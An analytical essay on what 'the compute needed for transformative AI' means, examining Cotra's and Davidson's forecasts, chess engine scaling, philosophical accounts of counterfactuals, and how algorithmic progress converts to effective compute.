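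With later algorithms, a much smaller machine could have played at Kasparov's level. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the blogger hippke (2020) limited how many positions the chess program Stockfish 8 could search. ("Hardware overhang" means that enough compute is available, but the algorithms don't yet make good use of it.) Stockfish 8 matched Kasparov's 2850 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other, at about 68 million instructions per second. A 1994 desktop computer could run at that speed. Hsu's estimate of Deep Blue's speed is about 120,000 times higher.

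The following year, hippke (2021) repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* and moved the date to 1997, warning that the match between old hardware and years could be off by a factor of a few. Comparing the number of positions searched is more direct. Stockfish 8 scored 2802 Elo searching about 68,000 positions per move and 2977 searching about 137,000. Deep Blue searched roughly 300,000 to 600,000 times as many, although the two programs do different amounts of work on each position.

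Hippke's own estimate of the overhang is only two to three orders of magnitude, because its baseline is not Deep Blue but ordinary PC programs, which reached Kasparov's level in about 2006. How much algorithms have reduced the compute needed to beat Kasparov therefore depends on whether the baseline is the first machine to beat him or the software people ran at home.

In chess, we can measure fixed-date requirements by running old programs on new machines. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke found that Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times as much compute as Stockfish 13 (2021) to play equally well in fast games. The compute needed therefore halved about every 19 months, somewhat faster than Cotra assumed for AI.

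Hippke tried to go further back by matching the 1990s program Rebel 6 against a current Stockfish, but Stockfish won all 1,000 games. The programs' published ratings imply about one draw in 2,200 games, so measuring the gap would have taken days of computing. A fixed-date requirement can apparently be hard to measure even when the old software still runs and compute is cheap, and nobody will soon be able to afford 10^36 FLOP to test the AI algorithms of 2020.

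Chess has a version of the print program. Endgame databases store the right answer for every position with seven or fewer pieces, so a program that has one can look up its move instead of searching. They take up 140 terabytes and add about 50 Elo points. A database of all chess positions would allow perfect play with one look-up per move, but it would be far too big to build. A neural network is a more practical example. Hippke estimates that the chess network Leela would play at about 3000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, a 1990s PC processor. Producing such a network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, but someone given the finished file in 1997 would have needed only enough compute to run it.

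So a forecaster in 1990 who asked an all-knowing informant for "the compute needed to beat the world champion" could have received correct answers five orders of magnitude apart. Similarly, agreeing on exactly what "human-level" means would not be enough to give the compute needed for human-level AI a single value.

### The minimum of several routes, or a mixture of several guesses

All four requirements are minimums, which matters when a forecaster combines several estimates. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how likely it is that 10^28 FLOP would be enough, and has two estimates of the 2020 requirement, with medians of 10^30 and 10^34 FLOP. Each estimate is a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of 3.

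On the lower estimate, 10^28 is two thirds of a standard deviation below the median, which gives a probability of 25.2%. On the higher estimate it is two standard deviations below, which gives 2.3%. An equal mixture averages the two:

0.5 × 25.2% + 0.5 × 2.3% ≈ 14%

But perhaps the estimates describe two separate methods, both of which would work at some price. Then 10^28 FLOP is enough if it is enough for either method. If the two prices are independent, the probability is

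1 − (1 − 0.252) × (1 − 0.023) ≈ 27%

The mixture has a median of 10^32 FLOP, while the lower of the two methods' compute requirements has a median of about 5 × 10^29 FLOP. If effective compute grew tenfold every two years, that difference would move the median date by four to five years.

The assumption of independence hardly matters here. However the two compute requirements are related, the probability that at least one is below 10^28 is between 25.2%, the figure for the method that needs less compute, and 27.5%, the sum of the figures for both methods. It does matter whether there are two methods, each with its own requirement, or two opinions about one number.

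A traveller might have two friends who remember different fares for the only train. One friend is wrong, and the traveller should average over which one, as the mixture does. If there is also a bus and the friends are describing different services, the traveller will take the cheaper one, so the minimum is the right calculation.

Cotra's mixture suits her question of which anchor's distribution best represents the minimum compute needed with 2020 algorithms. Each weight is the probability that the minimum falls in that anchor's range. An anchor here is closer to a range of compute than to a training method. Cotra explains in a note that any training run would count in an anchor's favour if its compute fell squarely within the anchor's range, even if the run looked nothing like her description. She thinks an evolution-sized amount of compute would very probably be enough, but she gives the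 evolution anchor only 10% because in most of those cases a smaller amount would work too.

Readers can easily mistake the weights for how plausible each method is. A reader who was certain that both methods in the example would work might then give each 50% and get 14%, when the right answer is 27%.

Cotra argues that by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may well have taken that route or a cheaper one, possibly using a method nobody has thought of yet. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky therefore treats her estimate as a "soft upper bound" and says that most of Yudkowsky's criticism overlooks this reading. Cotra herself treated her dates as a rough central estimate, because she also allowed for delays unrelated to compute.

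This kind of upper bound holds only if at least one of the routes works. Yudkowsky doubted that too. He suspected that the design behind the GPT models, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought a fairly similar design would probably be enough, with decades of improvement. So far the evidence favours Karnofsky. Alexander finds that the relationship between scale and performance had mostly held up by 2026, with one notable change in about 2024, when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering.

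## The definition by a hypothetical: 2020 experts with unlimited compute

Cotra's distribution is over a fixed-date requirement, one of the four quantities that "compute needed" can mean. Nobody in 2020 had nearly enough compute to measure this requirement, so she and Davidson define it with a hypothetical.

Davidson gives the most exact definition in a note. The requirement is the smallest amount of compute with which experts in 2020 could have trained human-level AI using 2020 algorithms, given about two to five years to experiment and design a training run. Cotra allows the same amount of time. Compute is unlimited in that the hypothetical can grant any amount, however large. Davidson's median of 10^36 FLOP is ten trillion times what it took to train AlphaStar.

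Shorter versions of the definition leave out the years the experts spend experimenting. Epoch AI describes the requirement as the compute needed with the architectures and algorithms of 2020. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) quotes Cotra's own phrase, "using only current knowledge", in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (an OOM is an order of magnitude). Leaving out the years changes the definition, because a team that experiments for five years will learn things it didn't know at the start.

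### What the definition leaves open

The definition settles what the researchers know when they begin. It doesn't say whether they are one company's team or the whole field.

The definition also doesn't specify how many attempts the experts get. Davidson lets them experiment with the new quantity of compute, so they might fail at full size a dozen times before they succeed. It is unclear whether the compute used in those failures counts towards the requirement.

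Data is another gap. One limitation Davidson lists is that the framework models algorithms and compute but not data or training environments. Cotra asks what would work if researchers had the data and environments they needed. But that data could include recordings of a finished human-level AI solving millions of problems, which would greatly reduce the compute needed to train another one. Nobody in 2020 could have collected such recordings, so the hypothetical has to be limited to data that people could have gathered at the time.

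If the experts have five years, they need a fast enough computer as well as enough total compute, which is why Kokotajlo's version of the hypothetical includes extra memory and bandwidth. In a 2021 interview with Cotra, Daniel Filan pointed out that a run of 10^30 FLOP on a machine performing 10^20 FLOP/s would take about 10^5 days, or roughly 300 years. Cotra replied that training can often process many examples at once. A model that needs 100 million data points might process them in 1,000 successive steps of 100,000 each. She thought this would probably work for the anchors that need less compute, but was unsure about the evolution anchor and the longest horizons.

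The definition also involves a second hypothetical. Cotra explains in the interview that a model is transformative if dropping it into the world of the time would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. Applying the definition therefore means estimating both what experts would have built with the compute and how that system would have affected the economy.

Finally, perhaps no amount of compute would be enough. Davidson assumes that some amount would be. Kokotajlo thinks this is obvious, since large enough neural networks can represent almost any function and researchers could search through designs until one worked. Kokotajlo thinks the real disagreement is over whether an amount like 10^35 FLOP would be enough.

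### Five years of new algorithms

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* words the hypothetical slightly differently, supposing that algorithms had "frozen at their 2020 levels" and that people had then made a concerted effort over several years to train the system. These suppositions conflict, because people who spend years working out how to use an enormous new computer will invent new algorithms.

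The field's work after 2020 gives an idea of how much the experts might find. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little data. A 70-billion-parameter model trained according to their results beat one four times as large that had used about the same compute. In 2024 OpenAI released a model that it had trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Language models and reinforcement learning were both familiar in 2020.

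It isn't clear whether either advance would count as a 2020 algorithm. Hoffmann's team mostly varied settings that everybody already knew about, which is what experts with a lot of spare compute would do first. The definition allows us to call their result either a careful use of old methods or a new method.

Alexander reports that algorithms have recently improved by a factor of about 3 a year, which compounds to 9 over two years and about 240 over five. Cotra assumed a factor of 1.3 a year, which compounds to only 1.7 over two years and 3.7 over five. The ambiguity would therefore have seemed minor to someone who shared her assumptions in 2020, but at the recent rate it amounts to up to 2.4 orders of magnitude.

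The true effect could be larger, because the experts in the hypothetical have far more compute for experiments than the real field had. In Davidson's own model, a shortage of compute for experiments can slow the discovery of better algorithms. The set of algorithms therefore depends on the amount of compute that the hypothetical grants. Write K(x) for what the experts know after their years of work with x FLOP. The requirement is then the smallest x for which

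R(K(x)) ≤ x

Suppose truly frozen algorithms would need 10^36 FLOP. If the experts make their algorithms 240 times more efficient, they need about 4 × 10^33 FLOP. If plentiful compute lets them make the algorithms 10,000 times more efficient, they need 10^32 FLOP.

Cotra seems to intend some of this. She doubts the genome anchor because researchers would probably have had to work out how the genome codes for a brain, or find something equally good, within two to five years. She also doubts that they could have found a much more data-efficient way to train a large network in that time, which is one way the lifetime anchor could be right. In both cases she counts a discovery if people could have made it within the period. A longer period would justify more weight on the anchors that require less compute.

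That definition is coherent, but the name "2020 algorithms" is misleading and can cause an error in the dates. Under a literal reading, a forecaster who compares the requirement for year Y with the compute available in year Y finds the year in which a project could begin, and the project might take another five years. If the training run takes place in year Y itself, its designers have only that year's algorithms, so a requirement that assumes five more years of discoveries is too low.

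One could restrict the experts to methods published by the end of 2020, allowing them to tune these methods but not add new ones. This would make the set of algorithms much more definite, although someone would still have to define where tuning ends. It would also make the compute requirement less relevant to real projects, because their researchers keep developing new methods.

Kokotajlo instead puts the years of work before 2020. A "Compute Fairy" makes every computer 10^12 times faster in 2016, and the whole field has until the end of 2020 to use the extra speed. A project that used 10^23 FLOP in our history would use 10^35 in the hypothetical. Kokotajlo estimates a 90% chance of transformative AI by the deadline, whereas Cotra's distribution gives about 50%.

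This avoids discoveries made after 2020, but it puts the ones made between 2016 and 2020 in doubt. Researchers with such fast machines might never have bothered to develop modern methods for running computations in parallel. Kokotajlo tells readers to ignore this thought because it goes against the spirit of the exercise. That is reasonable, but it makes the answer depend on which parts of history the reader agrees to hold fixed.

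The choice of 2020 is a convention. In a discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, one forecaster gives a distribution centred on 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. This is much lower than Cotra's median of about 10^35, partly because it includes three more years of research.

### Would they have succeeded?

Even if someone specifies the team, the data, the machine and the deadline, the definition still relies on sentences of the form "If they had had x FLOP, they would have trained the system." Philosophers call such a sentence a counterfactual because its first half describes something that did not happen.

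Some experts in 2020 had 10^23 FLOP and did not produce transformative AI, so at the low end the hypothetical can be checked against what happened. No one in 2020 had 10^34 FLOP, and philosophers disagree about what could make a claim about that case true.

Robert Stalnaker's *A Theory of Conditionals* (1968) uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have gone. His account evaluates the sentence by considering the world most similar to ours in which the team has 10^34 FLOP, and it assumes there is exactly one such world. The team either succeeds or fails in that world, so every amount of compute has a definite result, even if nobody can ever discover it.

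This is almost enough to define a single compute requirement, but we also need to assume that more compute never turns a success into a failure. Otherwise, the smallest amount that works could be a matter of luck. For example, the network might start from a lucky random state and succeed in the closest world with 10^33 FLOP, but start from an unlucky one and fail in the closest world with 2 × 10^33 FLOP.

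Davidson's wording has "could have trained" instead of "would have trained", which guarantees that a team that could succeed with some amount of compute could also succeed with more, by leaving the rest unused. But "could" also includes success by extraordinary luck. If one run in a billion would succeed at 10^27 FLOP, then the team could succeed at 10^27 FLOP, and the requirement would be much too low to be useful to anyone planning a project.

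In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis denies that there must be one closest world. A standard example, from Willard Van Orman Quine, uses the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they might both have been French or both Italian, and neither possibility seems closer to the facts. On Lewis's account, it is false that they would both have been French and also false that they would both have been Italian.

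Similarly, there may be many equally close worlds in which the team has 10^34 FLOP, differing in the order in which the researchers try their ideas or in the network's random starting state. If the team succeeds in some of these worlds and fails in others, then "it would have succeeded" and "it would have failed" are both false. Perhaps the team fails in all the closest worlds below 10^32 FLOP, succeeds in all of them above 10^36, and has mixed results in between. The requirement would then be a band four orders of magnitude wide. A forecaster could still have credences about where the band begins and ends, but the question of whether the requirement is at most 10^34 FLOP would have no good answer.

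Stalnaker later replied that one of the two sentences in the Bizet and Verdi case is true, but it is indeterminate which. On this view, some amount of compute is the requirement, but no fact determines which amount. This lets us keep reasoning about a single threshold, but it wouldn't help two people settle a bet on where the threshold is.

Alan Hájek goes further in *Most Counterfactuals Are False*. If a coin might have landed tails, Hájek argues, it isn't true that it would have landed heads. Similarly, a dropped cup has a tiny physical chance of not falling, so it is strictly false that a cup would have fallen if someone had dropped it. A research project can fail in many more ways. Even with 10^45 FLOP, the team might quarrel or miss an error in its code. So on Hájek's view, there is no amount of compute with which it is true that the team would have succeeded, and therefore no amount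 that is the requirement.

Many philosophers find this too strict. Lewis tried to protect ordinary claims about cups by treating worlds with freakish coincidences as less similar to ours. This defence doesn't help much with the compute requirement, because a five-year research project can fail without any freakish coincidence. For amounts of compute in the middle of Cotra's range, Lewis and Hájek would probably both deny that the team would have succeeded.

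However, Hájek accepts many counterfactuals about chances. It may be false that the coin would have landed heads but true that it would have had a 50% chance of doing so. The definition can be changed in the same way.

### A chance of success at each amount

Let s(x) be the chance that the specified team would have succeeded with x FLOP. A sharp threshold is the special case where s jumps from 0 to 1 at a single amount of compute. Otherwise s rises gradually, and "the requirement" is ambiguous until someone chooses a chance of success, such as 50% or 90%.

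A forecaster doesn't know the curve, so the probability they state for x is an average of s(x) over all the curves they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each one is. This average combines the chance given by each curve with the forecaster's uncertainty about which curve is right, so two forecasters can state the same probability and still disagree widely about the curve.

Ana is certain that the chance of success rises smoothly with compute. Her curve is the cumulative form of a bell curve over orders of magnitude, with its midpoint at 10^34 FLOP and a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. She also thinks attempts are independent, so a failure with one random start doesn't change the chance of success with the next. Ben is certain that there is a sharp threshold, but doesn't know where it is. His credence about its location follows the same bell curve.

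They publish identical distributions, with 16% at 10^32 FLOP, 50% at 10^34 and 84% at 10^36. Then a team makes one attempt with 10^34 FLOP, and it fails.

| Probability of success | Ana | Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt at 10^34, before anybody has tried | 50% | 50% |
| Another attempt at 10^34, after the failure | 50% | 0% |
| An attempt at 10^36, after the failure | 84% | 68% |
| At least one success in ten attempts at 10^32, before anybody has tried | 82% | 16% |

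Ben's 68% comes from ruling out every threshold up to 10^34. He had put 34% on thresholds between 10^34 and 10^36 and 50% on all thresholds above 10^34, and 34/50 is 68%. Ana was already certain of the chances, so she has learned nothing.

In the last row, ten attempts at 10^32 FLOP use 10^33 in total, a tenth of the compute of one attempt at 10^34. Ana thinks the ten attempts are much more likely to produce a success than the single larger one, while Ben thinks they are much less likely to. If Ana is right, forecasters should consider how many companies are trying as well as the size of the largest run.

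Neither forecaster is very realistic. Runs differ by luck, but an idea that is missing from one attempt is probably missing from the next. A third forecaster might expect a fairly steep curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude, and be unsure where its midpoint lies, with a standard deviation of about 1.94 orders of magnitude. Together these give the same published distribution. After the failure, this forecaster gives a retry at 10^34 about an 11% chance of success.

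Cotra and Davidson write more like Ben. The *Takeoff speeds report* forecasts that human-level AI will arrive once the effective compute of a training run exceeds the requirement, with no allowance for repeated attempts. Cotra's near-zero probability below 10^23 FLOP also fits a threshold, since one failure at a given amount of compute rules out every lower amount too. With a smooth curve, the number of serious attempts would matter too. But Cotra also writes of a "~50% chance researchers can train a transformative model" within the lifetime anchor's median, which could describe either a known chance or an unknown threshold.

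The example shows that users can't properly update a published distribution after a failed run unless they also know how much of the spread would remain if the forecaster knew everything except the luck of the run. The distribution doesn't include that information. A nearly sharp threshold is still a reasonable simplification in Cotra's case, because most of her spread is uncertainty about the anchors.

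The curve is better supported than a single threshold because it doesn't require a fact about exactly how a project whose outcome depends on chance would have turned out. But it still requires a definite chance of success, and "experts in 2020" have no particular chance until someone specifies which experts and what data they would have.

### Rerunning evolution

Cotra uses another hypothetical to define how much computation a brain performs. In it, evolution happens again, but N arithmetic units, each performing one FLOP per second, replace each neuron in every animal. The amount of computation depends on how large N would have to be for roughly human-level intelligence to appear in about the time it originally took. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons, so Cotra's central figure of 10^15 FLOP/s corresponds to an N of 10^4.

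She gets the figure from a simpler argument, which she explains in the interview. A synapse, the connection between two neurons, passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal takes perhaps one to ten FLOP. Synapses outnumber neurons by about a thousand to one, so the computation inside neurons adds little to the total unless each neuron needs more than a thousand times as much as a synapse.

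The rerun has a more extreme version of the problem with the 2020 experts. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that if the history of life started again from an early point, probably nothing like humans would appear. If so, there might be no N at which intelligence would appear, because it might not appear even with real neurons. We can repair the definition by using the N at which reruns would produce intelligence as often as they would with ordinary brains. This compares two probabilities, so no particular rerun needs to have a definite outcome.

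It also changes what the evolution anchor tells us. The 10^41 FLOP figure is the computation in one history that did succeed. We couldn't have observed a history in which intelligence failed to evolve, so our own existence is poor evidence that success was likely. If only one history in a thousand succeeds, blindly repeating evolution would take about 10^44 FLOP on average. (Cotra does think that engineers could improve on evolution, for instance with less noisy measures of fitness.)

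The rerun also assumes an existing planet, which engineers would have to simulate. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report* objects to using the anchor as an upper bound for this reason, and suggests that it might be too low by many orders of magnitude. Cotra thinks running the model would probably still take more computation than simulating its environment, but she isn't confident. The objection seems fair against calling 10^41 a safe upper bound, but much weaker against the anchors with lower compute estimates, which assume environments more like those that researchers already use.

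Joseph Carlsmith, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, investigated the brain figure separately in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Cotra describes his question as what hardware you would need to run the brain's "software" at human speed if you knew that software. The machine has to match the brain's performance on tasks but doesn't have to copy its every detail. Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough with the right software, and that this software could be very hard to find.

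Unlike the claim about evolution, this claim is only that a suitable program exists, whether or not anybody or anything would have found it, so its truth doesn't depend on luck. Once someone has fixed the tasks, the claim has a good chance of being simply true or false. But like the absolute minimum, it becomes trivial unless the definition rules out vast tables of stored answers. Davidson uses the figure only "to the extent that's a meaningful concept".

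In Cotra's training requirement, the size of the network depends on what a brain-like program needs to run, and the training compute depends on what people would have managed to find. Only the network size could have a precise value without an assumption about how lucky those people would be.

### Engineers and untried projects

Engineers use counterfactuals constantly. An engineer may say that a bridge with a 40-tonne limit would hold a 60-tonne lorry, even though no such lorry will ever cross it. People reasonably trust the claim because others have tested the same steel and loaded similar bridges to failure. If a philosophical theory implied that the claim was worthless, most people would reject the theory rather than the claim.

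Researchers can test parts of the compute hypothetical in a similar way. One of Kokotajlo's proposals for using 10^35 FLOP is to scan a brain, simulate it roughly, and search through billions of variations until one behaves intelligently. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah considered the same method for a worm with 302 neurons. Simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, or three dollars' worth of compute. Shah asked why nobody had already produced a convincing worm if the method was so promising. Kokotajlo replied that a worm's neurons might be harder to simulate, one for one, than a human's. The exchange gave a reason to doubt this method, though it didn't settle what would happen at 10^35 FLOP.

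Shah also expected the brain simulation to fail because so many details were unspecified, such as how to connect the neurons and how to feed in signals. Searching through all the options would use up the compute. Whether experts would have found a shortcut depends on what they would have thought of, which can't be tested the way steel can. The hypothetical is more like a claim that a software project would have finished a year earlier with twice the staff. Managers need such judgements too, but these are much less reliable than engineers' judgements about bridges.

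Nobody will ever run this experiment, because even if 10^36 FLOP became cheap, researchers could reuse the code of 2020 but couldn't forget what they have learned since. That alone doesn't mean there is no fact about how it would turn out. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on the day he died, even though nobody will ever know it.

But an informant who knew every event in history would know how many hairs Caesar had and still not know whether the 2020 experts would have succeeded, because their attempt is hypothetical. The informant would have to work this out from the laws of nature and the state of the world in 2020. If those don't determine the outcome, the informant could give at most a chance of success for each amount of compute, and only after asking which experts we meant.

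## Counting different algorithms on one scale: effective compute

To compare a real training run with Cotra's distribution, forecasters convert its physical compute into effective compute, measured in 2020 FLOP. They do this by multiplying the physical compute by a software factor, which equals 1 for 2020 algorithms. In Davidson's example, one FLOP with 2025 software may be equivalent to ten FLOP with 2020 software.

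Researchers can estimate the factor by comparing older and newer models. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b (2025) took about the same training compute, roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) compares gpt-oss-20b with older GPT models of different sizes and estimates an improvement of two to five times a year. Over five years, that compounds to between 32 and about 3,000 times, so matching gpt-oss-20b with 2020 algorithms would have taken roughly 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP.

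Other estimates cover an even wider range. The usual figure of about 3× a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers only pre-training (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) from 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about 6×. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is 10×, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2× and 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16× to 60×, based on models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less compute than any model before them.

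The table shows what the effective compute of a 10^27 FLOP run would be if each rate had held for five years. The last column uses the illustrative bell curve from the first section, with a median of 10^36 FLOP and a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude.

| Yearly factor | Factor over five years | Value of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 FLOP | Probability that it is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
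| 3× | 240 | 2 × 10^29 | 5% |
| 6× | 7,800 | 8 × 10^30 | 10% |
| 10× | 100,000 | 10^32 | 16% |
| 16× | 1 million | 10^33 | 23% |
| 60× | 800 million | 8 × 10^35 | 49% |

The higher rates are hard to believe over several years. Epoch AI points out that at 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. Some of the estimates may be wrong, but it may also be that no single factor describes the improvement.

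### One factor for every scale

Multiplying by a single factor assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. On a graph of capability against the logarithm of compute, a new algorithm would then shift the line to the left without changing its slope. Davidson's framework includes this assumption, since it treats all software progress as a multiplier that "merely decreases the compute required".

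The assumption fails if the new algorithms also make better use of additional compute. Suppose that with old algorithms, a model's error falls with compute C as

(C / 10^15)^−0.05

and that with new algorithms it falls as

(C / 10^15)^−0.06

At 10^15 FLOP the two are equally good. To find out what a larger run with the new algorithms is worth, we need the amount of old compute, C_old, that gives the same error:

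(C_old / 10^15)^0.05 = (C / 10^15)^0.06

C_old / 10^15 = (C / 10^15)^1.2

C_old / C = (C / 10^15)^0.2

How much better the new algorithms are therefore depends on the scale: they multiply effective compute by 10 at 10^20 FLOP, by 100 at 10^25 and by 1,000 at 10^30.

This can make the estimated compute requirement much too high. Suppose human-level AI needs 10^36 FLOP with the old algorithms, and researchers measure the advantage of the new ones using runs of 10^25 FLOP because they can't afford bigger runs. They find a 100-fold advantage and conclude that the new requirement is 10^34 FLOP. But the new algorithms reach the same error with about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, about thirty times less.

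In this example, both error curves fall steadily, so each new run still has exactly one equivalent in old compute. A forecaster can keep using effective compute by replacing the single factor with a conversion chart. The chart changes the distribution's width as well as its position, so a standard deviation of 4 orders of magnitude in old FLOP becomes 3.3 in new FLOP.

The chart is hard to draw because its upper end depends on how well the algorithms of 2020 would perform with something like 10^36 FLOP, which nobody can test. If those algorithms stop improving at some level of performance, no amount of compute would let them match a new training run that does better, so that run has no effective compute value on the 2020 scale.

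### Experiments with small networks

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested whether real algorithms behave like this. They trained small language models, with about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, on web text. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips.

First they ablated a small Transformer, the type of network behind nearly all of today's language models, by swapping its modern components for older ones and measuring how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. The components they swapped included the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters) and the way the network keeps track of word order. Most of the modern components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. All the improvements together, including the switch from the older LSTM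 design to the Transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate savings would give 21.7.

Next they trained three designs at a range of sizes. Prediction error, above a minimum that no model could beat, fell as compute to the power −0.093 for a modern Transformer, −0.089 for a Transformer with older components, and −0.067 for an LSTM. Replacing the LSTM with a Transformer therefore changed the exponent much more than updating the Transformer's components did. With these exponents, every tenfold increase in the modern Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM, measured as how many times more compute the LSTM needs to reach the same error, by about 2.4. In the experiments, this advantage rose from a factor of 8 at one level of error to 29 at a lower one.

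They also calculated how much compute developers saved by training smaller models on more text, a change prompted by a result Hoffmann's team published in 2022. This saving also grows with scale, at least for large runs.

In the revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023. They can account for a total gain of about 3,360 relative to an LSTM. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing of model size and text 3.7, and everything else 2.6. The first two are scale-dependent and multiply to about 1,300. On a logarithmic scale, that makes up most of the total:

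log(1,300) / log(3,360) ≈ 88%

At 10^16 FLOP, they estimate, all the algorithmic progress of the same period might be worth a factor of only 20.

The 88% is a share of the gain they can account for, which is smaller than the factor of 22,000 that *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives for 2012 to 2023. The difference could come from better data, which they didn't test, or from many small innovations.

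The larger worry is how far the paper extrapolates. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for using runs of at most 10^18 FLOP to draw conclusions about 10^23. The revised version still extrapolates more than four orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. Gundlach and colleagues tested making the difference between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller. Even with the error at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The experiments are good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but not of how large it becomes.

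Some improvements may depend on scale even more than Gundlach and colleagues assume. They assume a constant twofold gain from mixture-of-experts networks, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that put the gain at 7× and 20×, and in both it increases with compute. It also cites a study in which filtering out bad training data helps small training runs but can hurt very large ones.

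The timing of the improvements also matters for a distribution in 2020 FLOP. Researchers introduced the Transformer in 2017, so Cotra's baseline already includes it. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the effect of the baseline with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that use more compute every year. The algorithms seem to get 63% better each year when compared with an LSTM, but they are always twice as good as an ordinary Transformer. Applying a growth rate measured against 2012 algorithms to a requirement in 2020 FLOP may therefore count a gain that the requirement already includes.

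### Using a single factor anyway

Ho and colleagues knew about the problem when they estimated their factor of 6. They had combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability number for each model. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(compute) + b

The slope k measures how much extra compute helps, and better algorithms raise b. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). With the central values of 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, that factor is about 6.

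They point out that better algorithms could raise k instead, and that the savings might then be larger at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They didn't have enough data to test this, so they assumed the savings were the same at every scale. The factor of 6 therefore isn't evidence that a single factor is correct. The value of k is uncertain too. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, which correspond to yearly factors from 4 to 20.

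Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, write that Gundlach and colleagues have shown "conclusively" that the single-factor model is wrong. That seems too strong for a result that relies so much on extrapolation. But an appendix gives a helpful picture of what the extreme alternative would look like. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute, in arbitrary units. The usual model is

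capability = A × T

and the alternative is

capability = min(A, T) × T

When T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further has no effect until someone builds a bigger computer. An algorithm could therefore add nothing to capability now but a lot in ten years, so no single software factor would describe it in both periods.

The appendix gives another explanation for why past improvements favoured large runs. Researchers may have found those improvements because they were scaling up. People who can't afford large runs have little reason to look for algorithms that only help at that scale, and can't check that they work. If compute had stopped growing, researchers might have learned to get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent.

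If this explanation is right, past improvements are a poorer guide to what researchers would find under different conditions, such as the 2020 hypothetical, in which experts with 10^36 FLOP would presumably look for methods that suit that much compute. Past runs would be no easier to convert, because the algorithms we actually have would still favour scale.

### Which compute counts

So far we have treated the physical compute of a run as a known number. That was a reasonable simplification in 2020, when developers mostly trained language models on human-written text and the models answered straight away. Developers now also train models on text generated by other models, and with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Many finished models reason at length before they answer.

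When a model learns from data generated by another model, it is unclear whether to include the compute used to train that other model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. But DistilBERT learned from BERT's outputs, so BERT had to be trained first. Counting only DistilBERT's training gives 3% of BERT's compute, and counting both gives 103%.

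Ho and colleagues left models of this kind out of their main analysis. But companies often don't say how they trained a model, and Ho and colleagues suggest that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, may have learned partly from GPT-4.5.

Cunningham and colleagues report that little has been published on how the results of reinforcement learning depend on its compute, and that data on the training compute of models since 2024 is scarce. Forethought found no formula for converting reinforcement learning into an equivalent amount of pre-training. It expects the gains from reinforcement learning to depend strongly on scale, partly because a model that almost never solves a problem has hardly any successes to learn from.

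Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) treats reinforcement learning and long reasoning as changes that can't really be expressed as efficiency. We can still ask how much more pre-training a model without them would have needed to do equally well. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though the models cost considerably more to run. This comparison works only if a model without reasoning would have reached the same level with enough pre-training.

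Long reasoning also means there may be no single training requirement. Perhaps 10^31 FLOP of training would produce a system that does a job in a minute, while 10^30 FLOP would produce one that does it equally well in an hour. In Davidson's model, large amounts of run-time compute can bring full automation forward to reflect this tradeoff. A forecaster who wants one number has to set a limit on running costs, such as what a human would charge for the same work.

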